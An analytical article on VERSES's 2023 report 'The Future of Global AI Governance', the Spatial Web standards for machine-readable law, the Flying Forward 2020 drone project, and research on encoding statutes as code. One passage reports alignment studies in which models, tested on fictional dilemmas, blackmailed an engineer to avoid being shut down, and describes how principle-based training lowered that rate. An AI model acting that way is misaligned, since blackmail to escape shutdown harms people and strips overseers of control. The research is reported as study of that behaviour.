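# "The Future of Global AI Governance", the 2023 report by VERSES, Dentons and the Spatial Web Foundation

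## The report, its authors and the problem it set out to solve

"The Future of Global AI Governance" is a policy report that VERSES, an AI company then listed in Canada, published in July 2023 with the law firm Dentons and the non-profit Spatial Web Foundation. AI governance means the laws, institutions and technical rules that societies use to try to steer AI. VERSES and its partners wanted to do much of this steering through technical standards that would express laws and social norms in a form AI systems can read and follow.

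A technical standard is a specification that different manufacturers agree to follow so that their products work together or meet the same level of safety. VERSES's blog post *The Future of Global AI Governance*, which shares the report's title, gives the examples of petrol that suits any car and phones that connect over Bluetooth. Committees of engineers write many of these standards at bodies such as the IEEE, the professional association behind the Wi-Fi standard. Companies mostly adopt them by choice, unless a law or contract requires it.

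A socio-technical standard, as VERSES uses the term, covers social matters such as laws, values and permissions as well as technical ones. For a delivery drone, an ordinary standard might fix the format of its radio signals, while a socio-technical one would also provide a way to record that a hospital allows landings on its roof, that nobody may fly over the prison, and which authority set these rules. VERSES had in mind the IEEE's P2874, then a draft, which describes the "Spatial Web", a proposed network in which people, devices, places and AI agents share one description of the world and of who may do what in it.

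The drone is also an example of what the report calls an autonomous intelligent system (AIS), which is AI joined to devices, robots or networks so that it acts in the digital and physical world with little human direction. VERSES expected such systems to run smart cities and supply chains in the background, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the body without conscious effort.

### Who wrote it, and what they stood to gain

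In its announcement of 24 July, VERSES (2023) credited Dentons with the legal expertise, itself with the knowledge of AI and the Foundation with guidance. In a later company statement, Gabriel René, the co-founder and then chief executive of VERSES, similarly said that "the report we issued" drew on the VERSES team's experience, legal input from Dentons and advice on standards from the Foundation. It is fair to treat the report as VERSES's, with the other two as partners.

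VERSES had a commercial stake in the advice, because a government that wrote P2874 into its rules would have created demand for two products the company was marketing at the time. These were KOSM, which VERSES called a network operating system for distributed intelligence, and GIA, an assistant that ran on KOSM. Philippe Sayegh, the company's chief adoption officer, presented the report's case in Geneva a month after publication, at a workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency. His slides, *The Future of AI and AI Governance in an Autonomous World* (Sayegh, 2023), described the company's technology as based on the Spatial Web standards.

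The Foundation was closely tied to VERSES, which says it launched the Foundation. The Spatial Web Foundation's *Global Standards Organizations Collaborate On Governance and Interoperability Standards* (2021), which publicised its joint working group with the IEEE that August, named René as the Foundation's executive director and listed a press contact at VERSES. VERSES's 2023 announcements give only René's company title, so the overlap between the two organisations is certain for 2021 but not for the month the report was published.

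A smaller oddity of the same kind appears in a July 2023 announcement, in which VERSES quoted praise for the report from George Percivall and introduced him as "Distinguished Engineering Fellow and Vice-Chair" of the IEEE working group on the Spatial Web. VERSES states in a biographical note that his fellowship is with the Spatial Web Foundation, one of the three organisations that produced the report. A reader of the announcement would have taken him for an independent IEEE engineer.

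None of this makes the argument wrong. People who believe in a standard often build companies around it, and they may know it better than anyone else. But the July announcement was also a message to investors. It included stock tickers and a cautionary note in which VERSES listed the risk that policymakers would not use the report "as a resource at all". The company has since left the field. VERSES (2026) announced that René and his co-founder Dan Mapes had resigned in February 2026. In June, VERSES (2026) said that it would end its AI research and development because it lacked capital and revenue was too far off.

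That leaves Dentons as the one partner from outside VERSES's own circle, and the wording of its support changed within about a day.

### From "The Road to Autonomy" to the final title

On 5 June 2023, VERSES (2023) announced that a report called "The Road to Autonomy: A Path To Global AI Governance" would appear three days later. In the announcement, Peter Stockburger, a partner at Dentons US, said that the slow pace of the legal system allowed technologies like AI to develop unchecked, and that a standards-based approach "seems to be a very pragmatic and appealing way forward".

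In an update, VERSES (2023) kept most of the text but changed the date from 8 June to "June 2023" and replaced Stockburger's quotation. He now said that regulating AI raises novel questions of law for clients and regulators, and he hoped the report would offer "a new way of thinking" to people trying to balance innovation and moderation. The new quotation omitted his sentence in favour of standards, as did a very similar one he gave VERSES in July.

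VERSES gave no reason for the switch. It isn't good evidence of a quarrel, because a law firm with clients on every side of a regulatory question has ordinary reasons not to back one vendor's answer. But it matters to anyone citing the report as the view of Dentons, the world's largest law firm, because after the first day the Dentons partner's quotations in VERSES's announcements stopped short of endorsing the main recommendation.

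The report was due in June but came out on 24 July. By then the emphasis had shifted. René, who in June had asked for "global technical standards" and an international regulatory framework, now asked for socio-technical standards and an international regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new technology and the rules for it. The July announcement also introduced AIRS, a proposed international rating system for autonomous systems, and left out Flying Forward 2020, the EU-funded drone project that VERSES had cited in June as a successful use of the standards. The report itself still includes the project.

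Readers had to fill in a form on VERSES's website to get the full text of *The Future of Global AI Governance*. This account of its argument therefore relies on VERSES's own summaries and on the passages quoted in *Revolutionary Proposal Emerges for Effective AI Governance*, an openly admiring article on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site.

### The argument

VERSES wrote for people who make and apply rules. Its announcements name governments, regulators, legislators and legal practitioners, and promise them a "pragmatic framework" for making policy and securing compliance. The landing page for VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance* sets out four questions for these readers:

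- How can governments regulate AI systems that are on their way to regulating themselves?
- How can governance secure fair services for all individuals and communities?
- How can humans stay involved enough to keep AI in line with their values and laws?
- How can anyone encode and enforce laws inside the AI systems?

The first question already contains most of the argument. VERSES begins from two existing routes to regulation. One leaves matters to the market, which speeds adoption but may end with a few winners holding too much power and consumers left with little choice. The other goes through governments, which legislate slowly and, when they do not coordinate, produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. VERSES then claims that both routes share a "critical blindspot": they address the companies that develop and deploy AI and not the systems. (The July announcement is more careful. There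 the blind spot is only "potential", and regulators merely focus more on companies than on how the systems work.)

"The Future of Global AI Governance" predicts that AI systems will grow more intelligent and autonomous until they largely govern themselves, and that an approach that ignores this will eventually stop working. The systems themselves must therefore be able to understand the rules. To do so, VERSES says, they must first make sense of the world as people do, which requires a common language for describing places, things, activities and the rules that apply to them. With such a language, an AI system could explain its actions and people could correct it. As trust grew, they could let it do more on its own.

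The drone example shows the appeal of a shared format for rules. A regulator can fine the operator after an illegal flight, but keeping the flight legal depends on the drone having current information, such as whether the police have just closed a street to air traffic or the wind has passed the permitted limit. No official can supervise thousands of such decisions an hour. If every city publishes its rules as prose and every manufacturer translates them separately, there will be as many versions of each law as there are manufacturers. A shared format would let each city publish its rules once, in terms every drone can use, without requiring cities to agree on what the rules should be. VERSES is right to stress this last point, because worldwide agreement on a format is far easier to imagine than agreement on values.

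The report's argument is weakest in its use of the word "autonomy". VERSES notes that the word means self-governing and concludes that regulation must prepare for systems that govern themselves. But a drone that picks its own route around a closed street is autonomous only in the sense that nobody steers it. It has not chosen its own rules, and machine-readable law would plainly help it. A system that could decide which rules to respect could read a perfectly encoded law and ignore it. The report's case for urgency rests on this second kind of system, but its solution suits the first. Machine-readable law would tell the second kind what the rules are, but some further mechanism would have to make it obey them.

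HackerNoon adds in support that fines and restrictions influence people because people suffer from them, whereas a self-governing machine would not care, so correction has to happen in the code. This is true of the machine, but a company would pay the fine, and the company does care and can change the code. Product law has long worked this way.

### How blind were the regulators?

The claim about the blind spot was already doubtful when VERSES made it. The European Union's AI Act, which HackerNoon dismissed as an "arbitrary" sorting of AI uses into risk categories, also sets requirements for the mechanism of high-risk systems. These requirements appeared in the European Commission's first draft of April 2021, two years before the report. The draft required high-risk systems to record events automatically while running and to be accurate, robust and secure to a suitable degree. Their makers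 had to design them so that a person could understand their output, override them and stop them.

They remained in the final law, which entered into force in August 2024 and defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy". The Act also relies on technical standards, since a company that follows the officially recognised ones can presume it meets the matching legal requirements.

That reliance has since caused problems. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, largely because the supporting standards were late. The duties would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. VERSES could take this as proof that standards matter, but it also weakens the complaint that legislation is too slow, because late standards held the legislation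 up. P2874 was no quicker. The Foundation and the IEEE began working together in 2020, and the standard is dated 2025.

VERSES's description fits the United States better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both decisions concerned companies' obligations to the government. But American regulators had not ignored machines entirely, since in January 2021 the aviation authority published a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight.

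The worry about a patchwork has proved justified. When the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, all 193 member states took part, and Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a global system. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes that meeting and concludes that the two countries are moving further apart.

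The remaining blind spot is narrower than VERSES claimed. The AI Act places its duties on companies, which must show that a system meets the requirements before they put it on the market. It does not require a drone or a software agent to be able to look up the law that applies where it is and check its next action against that law. VERSES was right that this is a separate task and that a shared format could help with it. The format would add to the duties on companies but could not replace them, because someone has to translate the law into code and someone has to answer for the damage when the translation is wrong.

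## Rules that machines can read: the Spatial Web standards

The shared format that VERSES recommended has two parts. The Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) describes people, things, places, activities and the rules that apply to them. The Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) carries messages in that language between machines, so that a drone can request permission to land, for example. They correspond roughly to HTML, in which people write web pages, and HTTP, which delivers the pages.

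VERSES called writing laws with these tools "law as code". In June 2023, it described promoting standards for this as the "critical aspect" of the report.

### Twelve elements and the links between them

In the slides he showed in Geneva, Sayegh presented HSML as twelve elements in three groups. The table applies them to an invented drone delivery.

| Group | Element | In a delivery to a hospital |
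|---|---|---|
| Identities | User | The delivery company |
| | Authority | The city's aviation office |
| | Domain | The airspace for which the office sets rules |
| | Asset | The drone |
| Activities | Activity | Flying from the depot to the hospital |
| | Right | Permission to make that flight |
| | Credential | A signed digital certificate |
| | Claim | The statement that the company holds a licence |
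| Spaces and places | Space | The air corridor along the river |
| | Time | Between 2 and 3 p.m. |
| | Reality | The physical city, as opposed to a simulation of it |
| | Channel | The connection that carries the messages |

Named links such as "issued by", "held by", "occurs in" and "contingent upon" join the elements into a graph, and a permission is a path through that graph. The flight occurs in the river corridor and is contingent upon a right. A credential backs the right, the company holds the credential, and the aviation office issued it. Software can follow this path and find any break in it, such as a credential from an office with no authority over the river.

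An authority could use such a graph to approve an activity, prohibit it or request changes, according to slides from the working group that wrote the IEEE standard, *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*. It could also define a narrower activity in advance. For example, a hospital could allow rooftop landings only from the north and only in the afternoon. One flight may have to satisfy several layers of rules at once, set by a business, a state and a nation. According to the slides, the system must represent conflicts between these layers. A court or legislature would still have to settle any real conflict.

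### A wind limit, step by step

An HSTP message contains an HSML activity and is a request to change the graph, here from "drone at the depot" to "drone at the hospital". The receiving system checks the sender's credentials and the conditions on the activity before anything happens. *The Spatial Web*, by Sayegh, Tremblay and colleagues, describes HSTP as the basis of a "permissioned network by design", in which every interaction between systems requires a verifiable credential. On the ordinary web, by contrast, anyone can request a public page without saying who they are.

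Sayegh's own example of law as code was a legal limit on wind speed. He gave no figures, so all the numbers here are invented.

1. The aviation office publishes a rule that no small drone may fly in the river corridor when the wind there exceeds 10 metres per second.
2. At 14:00 the corridor's sensor reads 8. The drone sends a request for the 4 km route along the river, together with the company's credential. The credential is valid and 8 is below 10, so the system approves the flight.
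3. At 14:03, before the drone reaches the river, the sensor reads 12. The condition now fails, and the approval for that leg lapses.
4. The planning software drops the river leg and searches for another series of permitted activities that ends at the hospital. It finds a 5.5 km route through sheltered streets, where the wind is 7 metres per second and the same limit applies. The battery is good for 8 km. The drone requests the new route and gets it.

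Because the rule, the reading and the route are separate, the city can lower the limit to 9 by changing one number, and no manufacturer has to rewrite its software.

Even so, the rule is incomplete. If the drone is already over the river when the reading jumps to 12, it breaks the law whether it stays or flies out. A human pilot would make an exception without thinking and leave by the safest way, but somebody has to write that exception for the drone.

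### The five promised benefits

VERSES wrote that socio-technical standards "will ensure" five things:

- a shared understanding of meaning and context between people and AI systems
- explainability, because the systems' decision-making is modelled explicitly
- interoperability of data and models across organisations, networks and borders
- compliance with differing laws, cultural norms and ethics
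- authentication and authorization of activities, with privacy and security built in

Interoperability and authorization are the most believable of these, because formats and protocols normally provide them. Shared meaning is harder, since two systems can both use the label "wind speed" when one records gusts and the other a ten-minute average. Compliance requires a correct translation of the law and a machine that acts on that translation.

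The Spatial Web Foundation was more careful a year later, when it advised the US government on digital twins, which are live computer models of real things and places. Its *Request for Information on the National Digital Twins R&D Strategic Plan* (2024), written with VERSES staff, repeats the five benefits almost word for word, but presents them as needs that the standards are "being developed" to address. It calls for research to "elaborate, test and confirm" that the vocabulary gives trustworthy interoperability. It also estimates that the full graph would eventually contain about 100 trillion nodes, and asks for research into feasible ways to run it.

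A format for rules can't provide explainability by itself. A log can record that a drone checked the wind limit without recording why it then chose one street over another. VERSES turned to a particular kind of AI to make such choices explainable.

### Why VERSES added active inference

Active inference is a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who was VERSES's chief scientist. It describes agents as acting so as to reduce their uncertainty about the world. An agent of this kind has a generative model, which is a set of probabilities linking what it can observe (*o*) to hidden states of the world (*s*):

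p(*o*, *s*) = p(*o* | *s*) × p(*s*)

Suppose the drone cannot measure the wind in mid-river and must rely on a sensor on the bank. Before any reading, its model gives a 20% chance that the wind is illegal. The sensor reads "high" 90% of the time when the wind is illegal and 10% of the time when it is not. After a "high" reading, the chance of illegal wind rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The agent updates its beliefs this way, then picks the actions it expects to lead to preferred outcomes and resolve uncertainty. In larger models, exact calculation is too hard, so the agent minimises an approximation called free energy.

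An auditor can read such a model directly and find the reason for the detour in the entry named "wind above limit" and its number. In a large neural network, the corresponding information is spread over many unlabelled parameters. VERSES wanted HSML to supply the names, and Sayegh's slides call the combination "explainability by design".

The fullest argument for this is in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023). All seven authors, including Friston and René, belonged to VERSES's research lab, and they disclosed that they contributed to P2874. They propose an agent with three layers. The bottom layer chooses actions, the middle layer takes the bottom layer's conclusions as data and directs attention, and the top layer tracks where that attention is. An interface, possibly a large language model, would then turn the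 agent's record of its reasoning into ordinary sentences.

The paper makes a reasonable case that such a design is possible, citing an earlier model by Smith and colleagues (2019) that could report its own emotional states. But Albarracin and colleagues did not build a system, compare their design with other AI, or ask anyone to judge its explanations, so the paper is not evidence that VERSES's agents were explainable in practice.

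The proposed interface is a weak spot because a language model is itself a "black box", as the paper acknowledges, and could produce a fluent account that does not match the underlying calculation. An auditor could check the account against the labelled model, but the paper expects that person to be "fluent in the operation of such models". Even with every part labelled, a model of a whole city's air traffic would be much harder to read than four probabilities about wind.

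The standard also does not depend on active inference. The working group's slides define an agent broadly, as something that senses its environment, has a model of it and acts towards goals. Other kinds of AI could use HSML, but this would not change how explainable they are. VERSES presented explainability as a benefit of the standard, but it was mostly a claim about VERSES's own agents.

### From partnership to approved standard

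The Spatial Web Foundation and the IEEE began working together in 2020. The working group opened on 21 July 2021, and the Foundation contributed its draft specifications for HSML and HSTP. Three years later the group's members voted in favour of the standards. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* announced the result, but added that the group still had to answer comments from those who voted against and that a committee had yet to review the text. The Foundation told the US government that the IEEE had "accepted" the standards in July 2024 and that they would be available to the public by the end of the year.

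The IEEE did not give IEEE 2874-2025 final approval until 28 May 2025. IEEE (2025) lists it among 19 new standards and guides approved that day. Approval means that a document has passed the association's procedure, and adoption remains voluntary.

According to IEEE (2025), the approved standard is "identical in content" to a base document that the Foundation had supplied, and René chaired the working group. Outsiders commented on drafts and voted, but the base document and the chair came from the same small circle of people, which limits how much independent support the approval adds.

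The approved scope covers a good part of what VERSES had described. It includes a vocabulary for objects, relationships and activities, a way to query what is in a given space, and credentials that control access to devices, places and data. It also includes a contract language, readable by people and machines, for automatically carrying out "legal, financial, and physical activities". The scope omits explainability and any procedure for converting a statute into code and testing the result, although VERSES had said in 2023 that the standard could make regulations machine-executable. The contract language might be able to hold a law once someone had translated it.

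The approval also produced less usable technology than the announcements implied. The Spatial Web Foundation (2025) said that the IEEE had ratified HSML and HSTP, and its director of operations compared the ratification to the launch of TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet. But the working group's scope statement on its IEEE site describes a reference model that sets requirements for implementation specifications "to be developed". A reference model names the parts a system needs and what each must do. Engineers need the more detailed implementation specifications before they can build products that work together.

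The implementation specifications were at an early stage. The Spatial Web Foundation's *Spatial Web Identifiers (SWIDs) and SWID Documents Implementation Specification* (2025), which covers the digital names that every person, drone and place would have, was at version 0.1 in September 2025. The IEEE's page for the standard lists no further active projects by the group. The group's IEEE calendar had no upcoming events in February 2026, the month René resigned from VERSES.

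Use of the standards outside VERSES and the Foundation is hard to find. VERSES said it had built them into its product Genius. The Foundation reported completing a project with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a simulated lunar rover and lander shared data. *Aligning Spatial Web Terms to SUMO* (2024), from the Active Inference Institute, matches the draft's terms to those of another formal vocabulary. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't implement the standards.

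The nearest thing to an independent one is the MoonWalker Project, which links simulations of lunar rovers on two software platforms so that the rovers can collide realistically. Its *Technologies* page describes an "HSML API" as the connection between the platforms. The project does not spell out the abbreviation or mention the IEEE standard, though the subject makes a connection likely. The API exchanges positions and physics data, but does not check anybody's actions against a law.

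### Who checks the code?

A digital signature can prove that the aviation office issued a rule, but not that the code means the same as the statute. Even the wind limit, which is about as precise as law gets, leaves a programmer to decide whether "wind" means gusts or an average, and whether to measure it at the bridge or at flying height. Vaguer laws, such as a duty to fly safely, are even harder to turn into code.

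VERSES proposed that "appropriately authorized entities" encode the rules for their own jurisdictions. The Foundation's 2024 submission adds a method: AI reads the existing legal text, people check the result for accuracy, and large simulations test for cases where the code departs from the law. This is sensible, and simulation would probably have caught the case of the drone stranded over the river. But a simulation only shows what the code does, so a person who knows the law has to judge whether that is correct. The Foundation says that research is still needed.

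A cleaner solution would be for a legislature to enact the code together with the text of the law and specify which prevails when they differ. That would take new law in every participating country. Without it, a company whose drone followed the official code could still lose in court on the wording of the statute.

### Who has to join?

HSTP can refuse a request, but it can't physically stop a drone, and a drone that never connects to the network can take off without a credential. Its operator may be exactly the person the rules are meant to restrain. Even inside the system, registration is optional under the Spatial Web Foundation's specification, and the Foundation expects that most identifiers will never appear in a central registry.

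The proponents' best reply is that operators will want valid credentials if landing pads, charging points and hospital doors respond only to machines that have them. This incentive works well for a delivery company but badly for a smuggler, who needs none of those things. The Foundation goes further and imagines that systems would have to pass simulated tests before receiving "the credentials required to be deployed into the real world". Only a government could impose that requirement, and it would do so through ordinary law on manufacturers and operators, with inspections and fines. VERSES had presented its standards as a third option beside markets and governments, but this requirement would make them depend on government.

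### Formal rules or ordinary language?

In 2023 VERSES argued that AI systems needed a new common language before they could understand human laws. Leading developers have since made much progress using existing human languages. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a plain-English document that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends. Such a model can read a city's drone regulations as written and discuss what "safely" means in a particular case. HSML is weakest at this kind of interpretation.

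Two studies offer evidence that training on principles works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas cut the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI, few or none of them about blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on the written principles used in an earlier stage.

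The same results are a reason not to rely on this method alone. A rate of 19% is a large improvement, but it would be intolerable in an aircraft. Although later Claude models scored zero on these tests, Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the same result in situations the tests do not cover. Their research was also about whether a model behaves decently under pressure, rather than whether it applies the right wind limit at 14:03.

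A formal check has advantages for numerical rules. Comparing 12 with 10 gives the same answer every time, takes almost no computation and leaves a record that an inspector can verify. Proponents add that rules should be kept in a shared place. According to the abstract of *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, a talk introducing HSML, most systems bury rules and their enforcement in application code, where outsiders cannot easily inspect them. Training each company's model on its own written principles does not remove the risk, which Sayegh and colleagues also raise, that each system will interpret the same law differently.

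There is still a good case for machine-readable rules where the law is precise and the facts change by the minute. This case is narrower than the one VERSES made in 2023, and it does not require HSML. A city could publish its wind limits and closed streets in any well-documented format, and a language model could help write the code, as the Foundation proposed. HSML would add one vocabulary for every kind of rule in every place, which is valuable only if a great many cities and manufacturers adopt it.

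## The drone project offered as proof

VERSES could cite one large practical trial, an EU-funded research project on urban air mobility called Flying Forward 2020 (FF2020). Urban air mobility means using small, highly automated aircraft to carry goods or people over cities at low altitude. The report presented the project as evidence that machines could already read and obey the law.

The project began in December 2020. Unmanned Airspace's *Europe’s Flying Forward 2020 project marks first anniversary with six deliverables* reports a budget of €6 million and 12 partners in six countries. The partners set out to build the digital systems a city would need to manage drones, including a scheme for identifying operators and aircraft and a set of machine-readable rules. One difficulty was that aviation authorities are responsible for safe flight and city governments for the ground below, and these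 responsibilities overlap at low altitude.

The partners planned ten demonstrations at five test sites. Unmanned Airspace's *Europe’s Flying Forward research project announces 10 live demonstrations* lists the sites as the High Tech Campus in Eindhoven, the San Raffaele hospital in Milan, Tartu Science Park in Estonia, the University of Oulu in Finland and the city of Zaragoza in Spain. According to VERSES, the drones delivered medical supplies, inspected buildings for security and monitored large crowds.

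### Who led it?

VERSES told investors in June 2023 that FF2020 was "led by VERSES", and kept the phrase when it revised the announcement a day later. But the project's coordinator was Brainport Development, the Eindhoven region's economic development agency. CORDIS's *Shaping the future of urban air mobility*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, places the coordinator in Eindhoven, where VERSES also had its European headquarters. ETAG's *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, an entry in the Estonian Research Council's project register, names Brainport Development as coordinator and lists VERSES's Dutch subsidiary as one of the 11 other partners. Brainport Eindhoven's *Flying Forward 2020 (FF2020)*, the agency's own project page, misspells the company's name as "Versus Global".

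VERSES had an important technical role. The project adapted its operating system, then spelled COSM, as the digital map and control layer for the drones, and added a portal for running tests. But the Digital Toolbox, which the partners presented as central to their results, belonged to another Eindhoven company, Serendipity. Serendipity announced its share of the money in *European Commission Injects EUR 800.000+ Into Serendipity B.V.'s Digital Toolbox* (PR Newswire, 2021). Maastricht University published the project's research on legal texts.

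### The claim and the final account

In a passage that HackerNoon quotes, VERSES and its partners wrote that the FF2020 project had "successfully translated existing EU laws for Urban Air Mobility" into HSML. They said drones could therefore follow the rules, even ambiguous ones, "without manual intervention or human involvement".

"The Future of Global AI Governance" was published on 24 July 2023, before FF2020 had finished. The project was due to end in November 2023, and its last reporting period closed on 29 February 2024.

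The partners' final summary for the EU, CORDIS's *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, is much more modest. They had built a working proof of concept of the Digital Toolbox, which "will in future" help cities avoid dependence on one supplier, and compiled an overview of the applicable laws. They had also converted individual sentences of drone law into machine-readable instructions and put these in a searchable database. They had developed and tested methods for extracting information from legal texts "in order to try" to express regulation as rules that a machine could carry out. In their CORDIS summary of the first 18 months, they had promised executable rules only "as far as possible".

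The database is intended for people to use before a flight. Drone operators could consult it about ready-made risk assessments, and city officials could use it to gain a basic understanding of the rules. The summary does not describe a drone consulting the database in the air, and it does not mention HSML.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. VERSES's engineers may have encoded a few rules by hand, such as no-fly zones and height limits, and the drones may have followed them. That would have been a useful demonstration but not a translation of EU drone law, and drones with built-in no-fly zones were already on sale. To support the larger claim, VERSES would have needed to publish which provisions it had encoded, how many flights tested them and how often a person stepped in. Neither its announcements nor the final summary includes this information.

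### Can software find the law?

The project's legal researchers did publish figures. Their first study appeared two days after the report and dealt with working out which laws apply, a step that comes before any translation.

In *Retrieving Relevant EU Drone Legislation with Citation Analysis*, Van Dijck, On and colleagues (2023) tested whether software could find the relevant EU laws by following references from one law to another. They compared the results with a list of 30 laws that experts in the project had drawn up. The best-balanced search started from the 2021 regulation on U-space, the EU's traffic management system for drones, and followed references for two steps. It returned 28 laws, 20 of them on the experts' list.

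The ten it missed included the main regulation on civil aviation safety and the insurance requirements for aircraft operators. A third step found only one more of them, and brought in so many other laws that the share of relevant results fell from 71% to 18%. The method is quite good as a research aid, especially since the experts' list was partly a matter of judgement, but a drone that relied on it would be missing some of the laws it has to follow.

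The search also covered only EU law, because the available data rarely links EU laws to the national ones that depend on them. Yet national governments decide where drones may not fly. One Dutch order bans certain flights above 30 metres in areas defined by coordinates. Such a rule is easy to encode, but this method would not have found it.

Van Dijck and colleagues suggested that future research could combine their search with software that sorts provisions into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which might help automate compliance checking. So the university team in FF2020 saw automated compliance checking as a possibility for future research, though VERSES had just announced it as already achieved.

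### Can software tell a duty from a permission?

A second Maastricht team, Minkova, Chakravarthy and van Dijck (2023), tried the sorting step in *Low-Resource Deontic Modality Classification in EU Legislation*. They took 200 random provisions from EU regulations on all subjects. Three law students labelled the sentences as obligations, permissions, prohibitions, rights, powers or none of these, and the researchers trained small language models to reproduce the labels.

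The best model was right 91% of the time, but 133 of the 193 test sentences were obligations, so a program that answered "obligation" every time would have scored 69%. When the researchers gave each category equal weight, using macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.61. It correctly identified four of the seven prohibitions, one of the four rights and neither of the two powers.

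The type of mistake matters, even though these numbers are tiny and the models were far weaker than today's. One sentence provided that "only" certain activities "may" be carried out during a set period. The model treated it as a permission, when its purpose was to restrict. A drone that made the same mistake with "drones may fly only north of the canal" would have permission to fly north of the canal but no rule against flying south of it.

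### Can people agree on the answer?

Software needs correct examples to learn from, and the Maastricht researchers found these hard to produce. The project's publication list on CORDIS includes "The Art of Annotating Statutory Provisions", by Gijs van Dijck, which Maastricht University lists as a December 2023 workshop talk titled *The Art of Annotating EU Statutory Provisions* (2023). Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy later published the results of the annotation work in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024).

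After more than ten rounds of training, eight law students marked up the same 200 provisions in groups of two or three, with each group looking for different features. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pair who marked references to other laws scored 0.91. Agreement was 0.69 on obligations and only 0.25 on powers. The researchers then told the students where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and let them revise their answers. Agreement rose to 0.73 on obligations and 0.35 on powers.

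The results for "if–then" statements are the most relevant to law as code, because a program must specify what triggers a rule and what follows. Agreement on the "then" part was 0.59 at first and 0.57 after revision. When the students labelled 20 of the provisions a second time, some were inconsistent with their own earlier labels, and one student's self-agreement on if–then statements was slightly below chance.

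Many of these disagreements would not affect how a drone flies. Two students might disagree about whether a sentence contains one rule or two and still expect the same behaviour from the drone. The students also saw each provision without the rest of the law. But some disputes were about substance, such as whether a provision gave someone a right that the authorities could not withdraw. A researcher acting as arbiter later brought agreement close to perfect in most categories. The article concedes that he had probably applied his own reading as well as correcting mistakes. Programmers who encode a law also have to rely on their own reading of it.

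### "Fly safely"

VERSES and its partners knew about this problem. Their own example of an ambiguous law was "UA operators must fly safely", where UA stands for unmanned aircraft.

According to VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series, Part 2*, translation begins with software that looks for patterns in the legal text and picks out the times, activities, users, domains and spaces. In this sentence it would find a user (the operator) and an activity (flying). "Safely", the rule's only requirement, fits none of these categories.

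A programmer could replace the word "safely" with conditions. Suppose the drone must stay at least 30 metres from people and land with at least 20% of its battery left. A drone bringing a defibrillator to a dying man would break the law if it landed with 19%. Another could legally hover 35 metres above a football crowd that was letting off fireworks. More conditions would fix both cases, but nobody can list every danger in advance. This is largely why legislators use words like "safely", which leave unforeseen cases to the operator's judgement and, if something goes wrong, to a court.

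A regulator could instead set a limit on risk, such as one death per million flight hours. This limit is precise, but no sensor can measure the risk. The drone would have to estimate it from a model, and people would then argue about whether the model is any good instead of what "safely" means.

The report answers that encoding exposes such ambiguities. HSML could "explicitly identify ambiguous laws" and pass them back to legislators, who would draft the next law with machines in mind. VERSES and its partners called this a "virtuous two-way loop" between written and digital law.

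This is a good idea, and experience elsewhere supports it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes several government programmes of this kind, including New Zealand's Better Rules programme and Denmark's requirement that new laws be "digital-ready", both of which it dates to 2018. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts how researchers in France who were writing benefits law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, found an error in the official software for family benefits. The law itself was not at fault, but only the careful encoding exposed the error.

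The loop does not support the report's other claim, that drones already complied automatically with ambiguous rules. If HSML flags "safely" as ambiguous, the drone has no instruction to follow until a person supplies one. And if the legislature was vague on purpose, the wording may not need fixing.

Peter Stockburger, an attorney at Dentons, raised the same difficulty of translating legislation into code in the second webinar promoting the report, held some time after the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023. He gave the examples of laws that require people to be reasonably safe or forbid unfair business practices. Courts work out what such phrases mean, and he described the answers as "highly circumstantial". He then asked how laws to govern AI would be written in future.

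He did not reject the project, and his question does not rule out the report's answer. But he was the lawyer among the partners, and he described as an open challenge something the report had presented as done. Sayegh had also been franker in Geneva than the report was. On a slide headed "Promises and challenges", he told his audience that "the law is inherently ambiguous".

### What newer AI can do

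Language models have since made it much easier to produce a first draft of a translation. They can write code in specialised legal languages, although the code does not always run. *Closing the Loop* cites a test by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), researchers gave models up to three chances to repair faulty code for a logic checker. The models' results varied widely, and Claude ended with no invalid code.

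Code can run without errors and still misstate the law. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) is the most informative test of this because it uses a system that the public relies on. The Dutch government runs a website where people answer questions about a planned activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, and learn whether they need a permit. Experts had written the site's decision models by hand. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text behind 95 of them and asked it to write the logic itself.

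For 58 of them, he could run the official and generated versions on every possible combination of answers, 13,080 in all. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the system's questions and possible types of result, the two versions agreed in only 51–53% of cases on average. Structural similarity was a poor guide to whether the results would match. The generated logic for wind turbine noise was structured much like the official version but gave the same answer only 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin for a yes-or-no question.

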